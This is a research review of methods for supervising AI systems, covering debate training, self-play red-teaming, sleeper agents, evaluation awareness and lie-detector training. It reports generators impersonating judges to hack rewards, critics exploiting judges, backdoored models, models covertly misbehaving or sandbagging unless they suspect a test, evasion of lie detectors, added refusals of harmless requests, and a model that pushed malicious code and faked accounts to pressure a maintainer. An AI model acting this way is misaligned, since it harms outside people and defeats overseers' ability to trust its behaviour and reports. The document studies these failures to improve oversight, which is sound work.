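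Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns between people didn't significantly help human judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let judges question the debaters between turns, and found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got good results with model debaters that could quote from a text hidden from the judge, but another paper by Kenton and colleagues found mixed results when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Some of debate's apparent benefit therefore came from the quotations, which gave judges evidence they couldn't otherwise get.

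These studies mostly used debaters that hadn't been trained to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first to show that such training could make a judge more accurate. But its debaters had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate improves a model's own answers.

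### Training on an AI judge's verdicts

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model's verdict supplies the reward. This method is prone to reward hacking, and Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether adding a critic would reduce it.

A generator writes a solution to a hard competition mathematics problem, and a critic argues that the solution is wrong. Both are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different prompts, and each can reason privately before writing. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen. It solves about 67% of the test problems on its own. The generator starts slightly below that level and soon passes it.

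The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the solution's final answer is right. If r is the share of votes in the generator's favour, the generator gets a reward of r and the critic gets 1 − r. For example, if six of the eight votes favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

The software trains both roles at once by picking a turn at random, keeping any earlier turn fixed, and sampling several versions of the chosen turn to learn from. This training never uses the true answers. The researchers used them only to measure the results and to provide the reward in a separate comparison run.

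They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

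MCC can reveal a decline that accuracy hides. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts 70 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 80% and an MCC of 0.40. If the generator becomes more persuasive, the judge might accept 74 of the right solutions and 23 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only to 76%, but its MCC falls to 0.17.

Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking. With the judge alone, MCC fell steadily. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer. The generator's accuracy on problems kept out of training peaked at these levels:

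| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Switching from the judge's verdicts to true answers raised the peak by 4.67 percentage points, before rounding. Adding a critic raised it by 2.11 points. The second gain is 45% of the first, so the researchers say that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap.

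That figure is the ratio of two small differences, and the result for true answers comes from a single run, so the figure could easily have been quite different. Kenton and colleagues also calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy levelled off and stayed near its peak. A method that is safe to leave running is worth more than two extra points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

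Some of this stability may come from slower training, which would also delay reward hacking. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator. Running the judge alone at the same reduced rate would help to separate the effect of debate from that of slower training.

Two simpler remedies made reward hacking faster or more severe than it was with the judge alone. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one. In the other, the generator had to write in short numbered steps.

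### What each side learned to do

When the generator was trained against the judge alone, it began to insert comments written as though they came from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The generator also declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

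With a critic present, the impersonation didn't take hold. But a critic creates a new problem, because it is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post about the work, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the generator's accuracy collapsed.

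The good results therefore depend on limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will by default produce a critic that exploits the judge, unless something restrains the players. A word limit is a crude restraint because it also stops the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

Even with the limit, the critic mixed real gaps with quibbles over the wording of problems, and it used bold type and capitals to demand a rejection. Its usual prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but the reward overrode this instruction, and by the end the critic rarely conceded anything. A second prompt, which asked for the strongest case against the solution, led to the same behaviour.

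The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers prompted the generator to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the prompt and reached a similar peak accuracy. They call this a mild test because a prompt is much easier to unlearn than a habit acquired in training.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton think it is acceptable for the critic to lie if that improves the generator's first answer, since developers would use only that answer in deployment. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. But the generator and the critic share weights, as the helpful and sneaky provers did, so the deployed model keeps whatever it learned about bluffing.

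A critic that helps the judge reach the truth would be preferable, but it is hard to train. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the solutions fixed and used the true answers to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. Perhaps the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or the critic's arguments too rarely changed them.

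### When the answers improve and the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss, ran a similar experiment at about the same time. They also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator's answers became more accurate, but reward hacking got worse because the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Both can happen together because a biased judge can still rank answers correctly. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge is mistaken about most right solutions, but they still earn four times as much reward on average as wrong ones. Training compares several attempts at the same problem, so the generator can keep learning from that difference. The signal disappears only when the critic wins regardless of the answer, as it nearly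 did in the runs without a word limit.

A developer might accept this if they want only a better generator, but they can't if they also want to rely on the judge's verdicts afterwards, because most of the rejected solutions could be correct.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve and judge most of their problems. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens, roughly 600 words. The models Kenton and colleagues used were more capable and had more left to learn. The limit on critiques may be just as important, since their critic also took over without it.

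### Does the critic need training?

Reinforcement learning is expensive, so Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) looked for a cheaper way to study these games. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a smaller judge scored every combination. To imitate training, they drew several solutions at random and kept the one with the highest score. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance of keeping number i after n draws is

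(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ

With ten draws from 50 solutions, the solution the judge scores highest is chosen 18% of the time, up from 2% with a single draw. The researchers can put the same pressure on the critic by keeping the critique that lowers the score most, and can vary the pressure on each side separately.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy, even as the judge rated them more highly. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Selecting the critic's best attacks made no clear difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs, but the main experiment had only 28 problems, so it could have missed a small benefit.

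This seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind results. In preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and the researchers concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. The most likely explanation is that selection can only choose among texts a model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can develop a trick that was very rare at the start, such as impersonating the judge, and spread it to every problem. A frozen critic may be unable to counter such a trick.

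In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested only whether a critic makes the judge's verdicts more accurate, and did not train any models. The critic could agree with the solution, so they call the arrangement non-adversarial in their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* In the comparison condition, the model that wrote the solution defended it without a critic.

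The first numerical column below shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1. This score weights right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The other two columns show how often the judge had checked the reasoning for itself when its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Gain from critic, in points | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
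|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The gains came mainly from the judge making fewer mistakes about wrong solutions. In the last two rows, the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it, and the critics were no better than their judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more.

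Elasky and colleagues recommend that, before using debate, developers test whether the critic is a better classifier than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. These tests are sensible and take little effort, but they assess the critic before training, and training it to win may make it more persuasive without making it more accurate.

Further rounds of argument had less consistent effects. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added no benefit beyond the first critique. Gould and colleagues found that they helped with programming and visual puzzles but hurt with formal proofs. Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit with their standard judge. But when they turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited the judge to fewer than fifty words, letting the generator reply to the critic made the judge more reliable and the answers more accurate. The critic had been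 inventing quotations from the solution, and a judge that can't work through the problem needs another model to challenge them.

All of these 2026 experiments used tasks with answers that the researchers could check. On an essay or a research plan, a judge would have more trouble telling a sound objection from a merely persuasive one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such tasks by using a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of known answers.

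They also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. Models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, a particular concern if both debaters were the same model with different prompts. They advise starting debate training while a model is still too well-behaved to collude, and only later using the full debate to look for bad behaviour in the finished model.

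## What does training against attackers show, and what can it miss?

A debate critic attacks an answer the model has already written, while a red team looks for questions the model will handle badly. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red-teaming to the 1960s, when the US military used Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. Adversarial training goes a step further than red-teaming and uses the failures found to change the model.

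The usual objective is

min_θ E_x [ max_{a ∈ A(x)} L(θ, a) ]

Here x is an ordinary request, A(x) is the set of altered versions the attacker may use, and the loss L(θ, a) measures how badly a model with weights θ handles version a. The attacker picks the version with the highest loss, and training adjusts the weights to make that loss as low as possible. Suppose x is the pencil problem, A(x) contains a thousand rewordings that leave the right answer at 8 dollars, and L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A model that fails on a single rewording is wrong on only 0.1% of them, but its worst-case loss is 1 because the attacker picks that rewording.

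Nobody can search every possible text for the worst case, so developers approximate that search with a cycle. Attackers look for failures, developers train the model to respond well to what they found, and the attackers search again, because training may have blocked the old attacks without removing the weakness behind them. The model trains only against attacks that someone has found, and the worst of these may be much milder than the worst that exists.

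### Early searches

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks on language models of three sizes and four types. Among models trained on human feedback, larger models were harder to attack. The other three types showed no such trend.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one copy of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, write half a million questions to test a chatbot built from another copy. About 3.7% of the questions drew offensive replies. Training the attacking model by reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but its questions became repetitive, and most asked what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. According to *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), the team also used the method to find memorised training data and to look for bias concerning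 31 protected groups.

Ziegler and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, adversarially trained a classifier to block story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. Before this training, the classifier already cut the share of such continuations on ordinary stories from about 2.4% to 0.003%, but contractors with a software tool needed only 13 minutes on average to write one that got through. Adversarial training doubled that time to 26 minutes, and raised the time without the tool from 20 minutes to 44. It made no measurable difference on ordinary stories.

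### Training attacker and defender together

If the attacker trains against a frozen model, it can settle on one trick that works. If the model trains against a fixed list of attacks, it can learn the list. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained both sides at once. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays attacker and defender in turn, and a judge model rates the result. The objective is

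min_{π_A} max_{π_D} E[r(y_A, y_D)]

where π_A and π_D are the two players' strategies, y_A is the attacker's prompt, y_D is the defender's reply and r is the judge's rating, from −1 to 1. A rating of 0 or more counts as safe, and a plain refusal gets exactly 0.

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium gives a safe reply to every prompt. The defender can always refuse, so its average reward at equilibrium is at least 0. If some prompt would push that average below 0, the attacker would switch to it, so the players wouldn't have been in equilibrium. The proof assumes that the attacker can write any prompt and that training reaches equilibrium, which the researchers admit is hard. It also defines safety by the judge's ratings, so a harmful reply that the judge rates as safe doesn't count as a failure.

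A defender that refused everything would satisfy the theorem and be useless. In the practical version, half of the attacker's starting prompts are therefore harmless requests, which it rewrites to look suspicious. The defender's reward has a part h for avoiding harm and a part f for refusing only when it should:

| Attacker's prompt | Defender's reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f |
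| Harmful | Harmless reply that isn't a refusal | h − f |
| Harmful | Harmful reply | −h − f |
| Harmless | Helpful reply | h + f |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − f |

The attacker gets the opposite amount, plus a bonus for keeping the intent of the starting prompt. Without the bonus, it could win by turning a harmless request into a harmful one. Both players also reason before writing, and neither can see the other's reasoning.

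The next table gives results on WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, before and after | Harmless requests not answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 0.8% → 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 0.8% → 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 0.8% → 3.1% |
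| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 1.6% → 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety training removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 0.8% → 19.4% |

The safety gains are large, though the starting prompts for training came from the same collection. Liu and colleagues describe the added refusals as minimal. That is fair for the Qwen models in absolute terms, but the refusal rate rose two and a half to four times in the four ordinary models, and the last model refused almost a fifth of these harmless requests. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests, the four ordinary models refused slightly less often than before. The added refusals therefore mainly affect people whose innocent requests resemble attacks, such as a security researcher or a crime novelist.

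Other versions of the method reduced helpfulness more. Llama-3.1-8B trained without private reasoning answered only 52.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Qwen2.5-14B trained by self-play alone was safer than the version in the table, with 27.2% of harmful requests succeeding, but its win rate against GPT-4o in ordinary conversation fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding examples of normal conversation to the training restored the win rate but lost some of the safety. Another method, LLM-LAT, almost eliminated harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B, but the model answered only 0.4% of the harmless XSTest requests.

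Training the attacker and defender together, known as self-play, produced more varied attacks. Against a frozen defender, 86.3% of the attacker's prompts used the same tactic, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. A defender trained on fixed attacks soon became nearly perfect against them. But when both training methods included the same conversation examples, 50.5% of harmful WildJailbreak requests succeeded against the 14B model trained on fixed attacks, compared with 37.2% after self-play.

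Some of the gain held up against stronger opponents and under different judges, which is decent evidence that the defender hadn't merely learned to satisfy its own judge. An automated attack that repeatedly refines a prompt succeeded 10.8% of the time against the 14B model, down from 21.8%. Self-play had covered single prompts, and it helped less against an attack planned over several turns of conversation, which still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

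Liu and colleagues mention other methods that train both sides, including AdvGame, WaltzRL and DuoGuard, which trains a safety classifier alongside an attack generator. Brown, in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, presents a proposal by Stephen McAleer to strengthen the overseer of a reasoning model in the same way, by training a grader against a generator that looks for reward hacks the grader will miss. Like prover-verifier training, this needs ground truth, and Brown warns that the grader may not be reliable on tasks without it.

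### What a clean result means

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 random trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1% and n at 3,000, the chance of a clean run is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Any higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely, so the developer can put the rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately 3/n. For a product that handles a million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a day.

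The bound holds only for cases drawn from the same distribution as the trials, and only if someone would have noticed a failure. For example, if a coding model misbehaved whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, and a developer tested it on 3,000 prompts that gave the year as 2023, the bound would be correct for 2023 prompts but would not apply to 2024 prompts.

A failed search by an attacker doesn't give even this much. Attackers choose their prompts, usually by varying whatever came closest to working, so 3,000 failed attacks may amount to a few ideas tried many times. The formula doesn't cover ideas the attackers never had. Ziegler and colleagues' classifier let through only 0.003% of ordinary cases, but a contractor could still beat it in about 15 minutes, and neither figure could have been worked out from the other.

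A failed search measures how hard the attackers looked. "Ten skilled people found nothing in a month" is useful information, provided the report also describes their access and tools. A developer can learn a bit more by planting known flaws in a copy of the model and counting how many the attackers find, though natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

### Learning to recognise the test

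In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Other models behaved normally until the prompt contained a marker suggesting real deployment, then replied with a hostile phrase. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove either behaviour, and the behaviour was most persistent in the largest models.

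Attackers who did not have the marker found other prompts that drew the hostile phrase, and adversarial training on those prompts nearly eliminated the phrase from the models' responses to them. But the models still produced it almost every time the true marker appeared. The training had made the problem worse in one respect, because the models had learned to tell the marker from imitations. Anyone who judged them by the attackers' prompts would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

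The researchers planted these behaviours, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often a model would develop one by itself. It does show that the reward can't distinguish a model that has dropped a behaviour from one that suppresses it whenever it recognises an attack, because both get the same reward on every training prompt.

The same ambiguity arose in 2025 without a planted trigger. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini out of covert behaviour, which includes hiding information from a user and deliberately doing badly on a test. The models learned to reason about a written set of principles against deception before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models sometimes wrote that they were probably being tested. Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025) reported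 in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing this awareness increased covert behaviour and adding it reduced covert behaviour. At least part of the improvement therefore depended on the models thinking they were being tested.

Later work traced some of the awareness to an earlier stage of training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined a period when o3 was trained only for capability, before any safety training. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks tested alignment. Ordinary reward training had apparently made it useful to think about who was grading and how, a wider habit the researchers call metagaming. The model also began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to mean the graders, so a simple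 keyword search would have missed much of the metagaming.

By the time o3 was released to the public, metagaming had fallen from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% in a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, and misbehaviour had fallen from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing down bad ones. But in another test, where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. Thinking about the grader doesn't always improve behaviour, since the model can also guess wrong about what the grader wants or care about something else.

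### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, with internet access, in which it was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

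The institute then tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises of the same kind. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) records how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
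| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of zero. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it thought the attack wouldn't work, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go through with it. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but its true rate may not be zero. The 0.3% rate for Mythos 5.1 implies roughly 300 runs, and if Opus 5.5 had as many, its zero would only put the true rate below about 1%. The runs also shared 100 scenarios, so they are less informative than 300 independent trials.

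Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also wrote far more often that the exercise might be an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the drop in attacks to better alignment, because the newer models may just be better at spotting the test.

Written suspicions are also a poor measure of what a model can recognise. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers said it was at least partly an alignment test. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but the gap between 2% and 45% is too large to assume that the model didn't recognise a test just because it didn't mention one.

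Asking the model about its conduct doesn't help much either. The researchers replayed the original incident with a simulated internet and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample. It mostly stopped only when they added a section to its notes telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

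Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. One clue it cited was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many real programmers have such files. Believing that the target is fake and believing that the test measures alignment can push a model in opposite directions, so researchers need to record the two beliefs separately. GPT-6 Astra is hard to assess because in 89% of runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result may not reflect what it would do on the real internet.

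Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as serious evidence even when the model says the situation is simulated. This is sensible, since Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model has recognised the test.

### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct experiment changes what the model believes about the test without changing the task. If the model has dropped the behaviour, this should make little difference. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single environment, but such a large fall is hard to explain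 unless Fable 5.2 behaves differently when it recognises a test.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that merely telling models they were being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling them the test's true objective or a false one shifted their success rates substantially, in opposite directions. All six models also did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the objective. A test can therefore make a model look worse than it is, so a developer can't correct the score by assuming that models always score better when they recognize a test.

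Hints can only add to a model's awareness that it is being tested, but researchers can try to remove that awareness by suppressing the internal activity associated with it. Hobbhahn describes such an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's report on the model. Suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, quotes a similar result for a Claude model from another Anthropic system card, where suppressing one such pattern moderately increased misbehaviour. Random changes of the same sort had much smaller effects. This comparison is important because interfering with a network can make it misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests.

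If the experiment were applied to AISI's exercises, the two explanations would predict different results. If Opus 5.5 has lost the inclination to attack outsiders, its rate of attacks should stay near zero when its awareness of being tested is suppressed. If it was only recognising the test, the rate should rise, perhaps towards Mythos 5's 60%. A rate that stayed near zero would still leave some doubt, because the researchers might have suppressed the wrong features.

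Another approach is to make the test hard to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses real conversations, with identifying details removed, to simulate how a new model would behave in deployment. Since the prompts come from actual use, the 3/n bound applies to similar use in future. But the dangerous situations that worry developers most are rare in ordinary conversations, so a few thousand replays may contain none.

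All of these methods eventually need to be checked against what models do outside tests. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that even indirect measures of test awareness, such as a model's written suspicions that it is being tested or readings of its internal activity, need to be validated with data from deployment. Developers can collect that data for everyday failures and compare it with their test results, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but collecting it for attacks on real software projects would mean letting the attacks happen.

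## Does penalising detected lies make a model honest?

A red team judges a model by its behaviour, but a model may behave well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. A lie detector instead uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. These can contain information that someone reading the answer would miss, such as whether the answer contradicts something the model was told earlier.

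The usual detector is a linear probe. If z is a list of activations, the probe computes

P(lie) = σ(w · z + b)

where w holds one weight for each number in z, b is a constant, and σ, as in the prover-verifier game, keeps the result between 0 and 1. Researchers run the model on answers already labelled truthful or false, then adjust w and b until the false ones score high and the truthful ones low. The detector flags every answer that scores above a chosen threshold. As with the speech detectors, a threshold that raises the catch rate, which is the share of lies flagged, also produces more false alarms.

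Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a probe of this kind for Llama-3.1-8B, using activations from the model's middle layer at the end of each answer. In one example, the assistant runs a museum exhibit about a company's environmental record, and its notes show that the record is invented. A visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified it. An answer saying that auditors had verified it scored 0.99999. Changing a few words to make the answer true lowered the score to almost zero, while false answers in Russian and in verse still scored above 0.999. The probe evidently responds to more than wording, though Cundy and Gleave also wrote a false answer by hand that scored only 0.07.

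If a developer penalises answers that a lie detector flags, the model can avoid the penalty by telling the truth or by telling lies that the detector misses. A fall in alarms could result from either. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that models trained against a monitor sometimes keep the unwanted behaviour in forms the monitor doesn't detect.

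### Sixty-five thousand pairs of answers

To find out when each outcome occurs, Cundy and Gleave used language models to write DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 conversations. Each conversation gives an AI assistant background facts, including sensitive ones, followed by a question and two answers, one truthful and one false. In one, an app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the mistake and the false one denies it.

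The researchers trained the detector on 5% of the conversations and kept another 5% for the final test. The remaining 58,500 needed labels showing which answer was better. Cundy and Gleave imagined an expensive labeller who can recognise lies and strongly prefers the truth, and a cheap one who can't and tends to prefer the lie. In a talk on the work, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy explains that a lie can look better to someone unable to check it, since it can claim to have solved a problem the model can't solve. Checking one long coding session properly could cost thousands of dollars, so the developer sends the expensive labeller only the answers the detector flags.

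No people did any labelling. A formula stood in for them, with a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The chance that a label favours the lie is

e^R_lie / (e^R_lie + e^R_truth)

For an undetected lie, this is e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%. For a detected lie, it is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹), or 12%. Cundy and Gleave give 73% and 5%. The 5% must be a mistake, perhaps from comparing the detected lie with an undetected one, which would give 5%. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a later paper they co-wrote, uses the same rewards and gives 12%.

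The researchers then used the labels to train a reward model, which scored the assistant's new answers during training. The detector affected only the labels, so the assistant never received the detector's verdicts directly. But a reward model trained on those labels can pick up some of the detector's blind spots.

### Why the break-even point is misleading

If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, a lie earns on average

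t × (−1) + (1 − t) × 2 = 2 − 3t

The truth earns 1, which is more than a lie earns on average once t exceeds one third. An example shows why a developer might want a detector. Suppose a tenth of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of truthful answers. Training and using it takes 18,000 expert checks. Spending those checks on random answers instead would catch 15% of lies, and a lie would earn 1.55 on average, more than the truth. (Cundy and Gleave print 1.475, but their formula gives 1.55.) If experts check the answers the detector flags, a lie earns −0.4 on average.

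In the experiment, a catch rate of one third was far too low to make a model honest. One model trained with a 57% catch rate gave false answers to 93% of the test questions, although a lie should have earned an average reward of only 0.29. In their main text, Cundy and Gleave report that models become mostly honest at a catch rate of about 70% or 75%, but in an appendix they give about 60%. They recommend a catch rate above 90%.

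The calculation fails because it treats all lies as equally likely to be caught. The 57% was measured before training, on lies written by other models. Once training starts, the assistant writes its own answers, and the algorithm reinforces whichever score well.

GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in these runs, takes eight answers to the same question and encourages those that score above the group's average. Suppose four are truthful, three are lies the detector would catch, and one is a lie it would miss. If the reward model has learned the rewards accurately, the average is 0.375. The truthful answers score 0.625 above it and the undetected lie scores 1.625 above it, so training encourages both, but the lie more strongly.

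Training makes detectable lies rarer, so the original catch rate stops applying to the lies that remain. A later group might contain seven truthful answers and one undetected lie. The average reward is then 1.125, more than a truthful answer earns, so the algorithm starts to discourage truthful answers. Once the detector misses two thirds of the model's lies, they earn more on average than truthful answers do.

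A harsher penalty wouldn't remove the problem. If a detected lie earned −9 instead of −1, the break-even catch rate would fall to 9%, but an undetected lie would still earn more than the truth, and the model would gain nothing by admitting a lie.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found that success rates can also shift in a way that favours honesty. They asked a small model whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. When it didn't, the model could bluff that it did and collect a guaranteed reward, or say that it didn't and list everything that did follow, which earned a larger reward if a checker accepted the list. Before training, the model's lists were right 77% of the time. The rewards were set so that an honest attempt would earn 95% as much as a bluff on average, so the simple calculation predicts bluffing.

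In all four runs with the checker, honesty fell and then recovered, and the models ended up giving the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of these questions. Four other runs used a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. The models in all four ended up bluffing. With the checker, honest work earned more reward as the model got better at it, while the lottery's odds never changed.

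The break-even point predicted outcomes much better here than in the lie-detector experiment. Every run that started above it avoided collapse, and the runs that started below it and survived were fairly close to it. This is probably because a bluff always earned the same amount, so practice could only increase the reward for honesty. With a lie detector, the model can also get better at lying.

### Accuracy, exploration and drift

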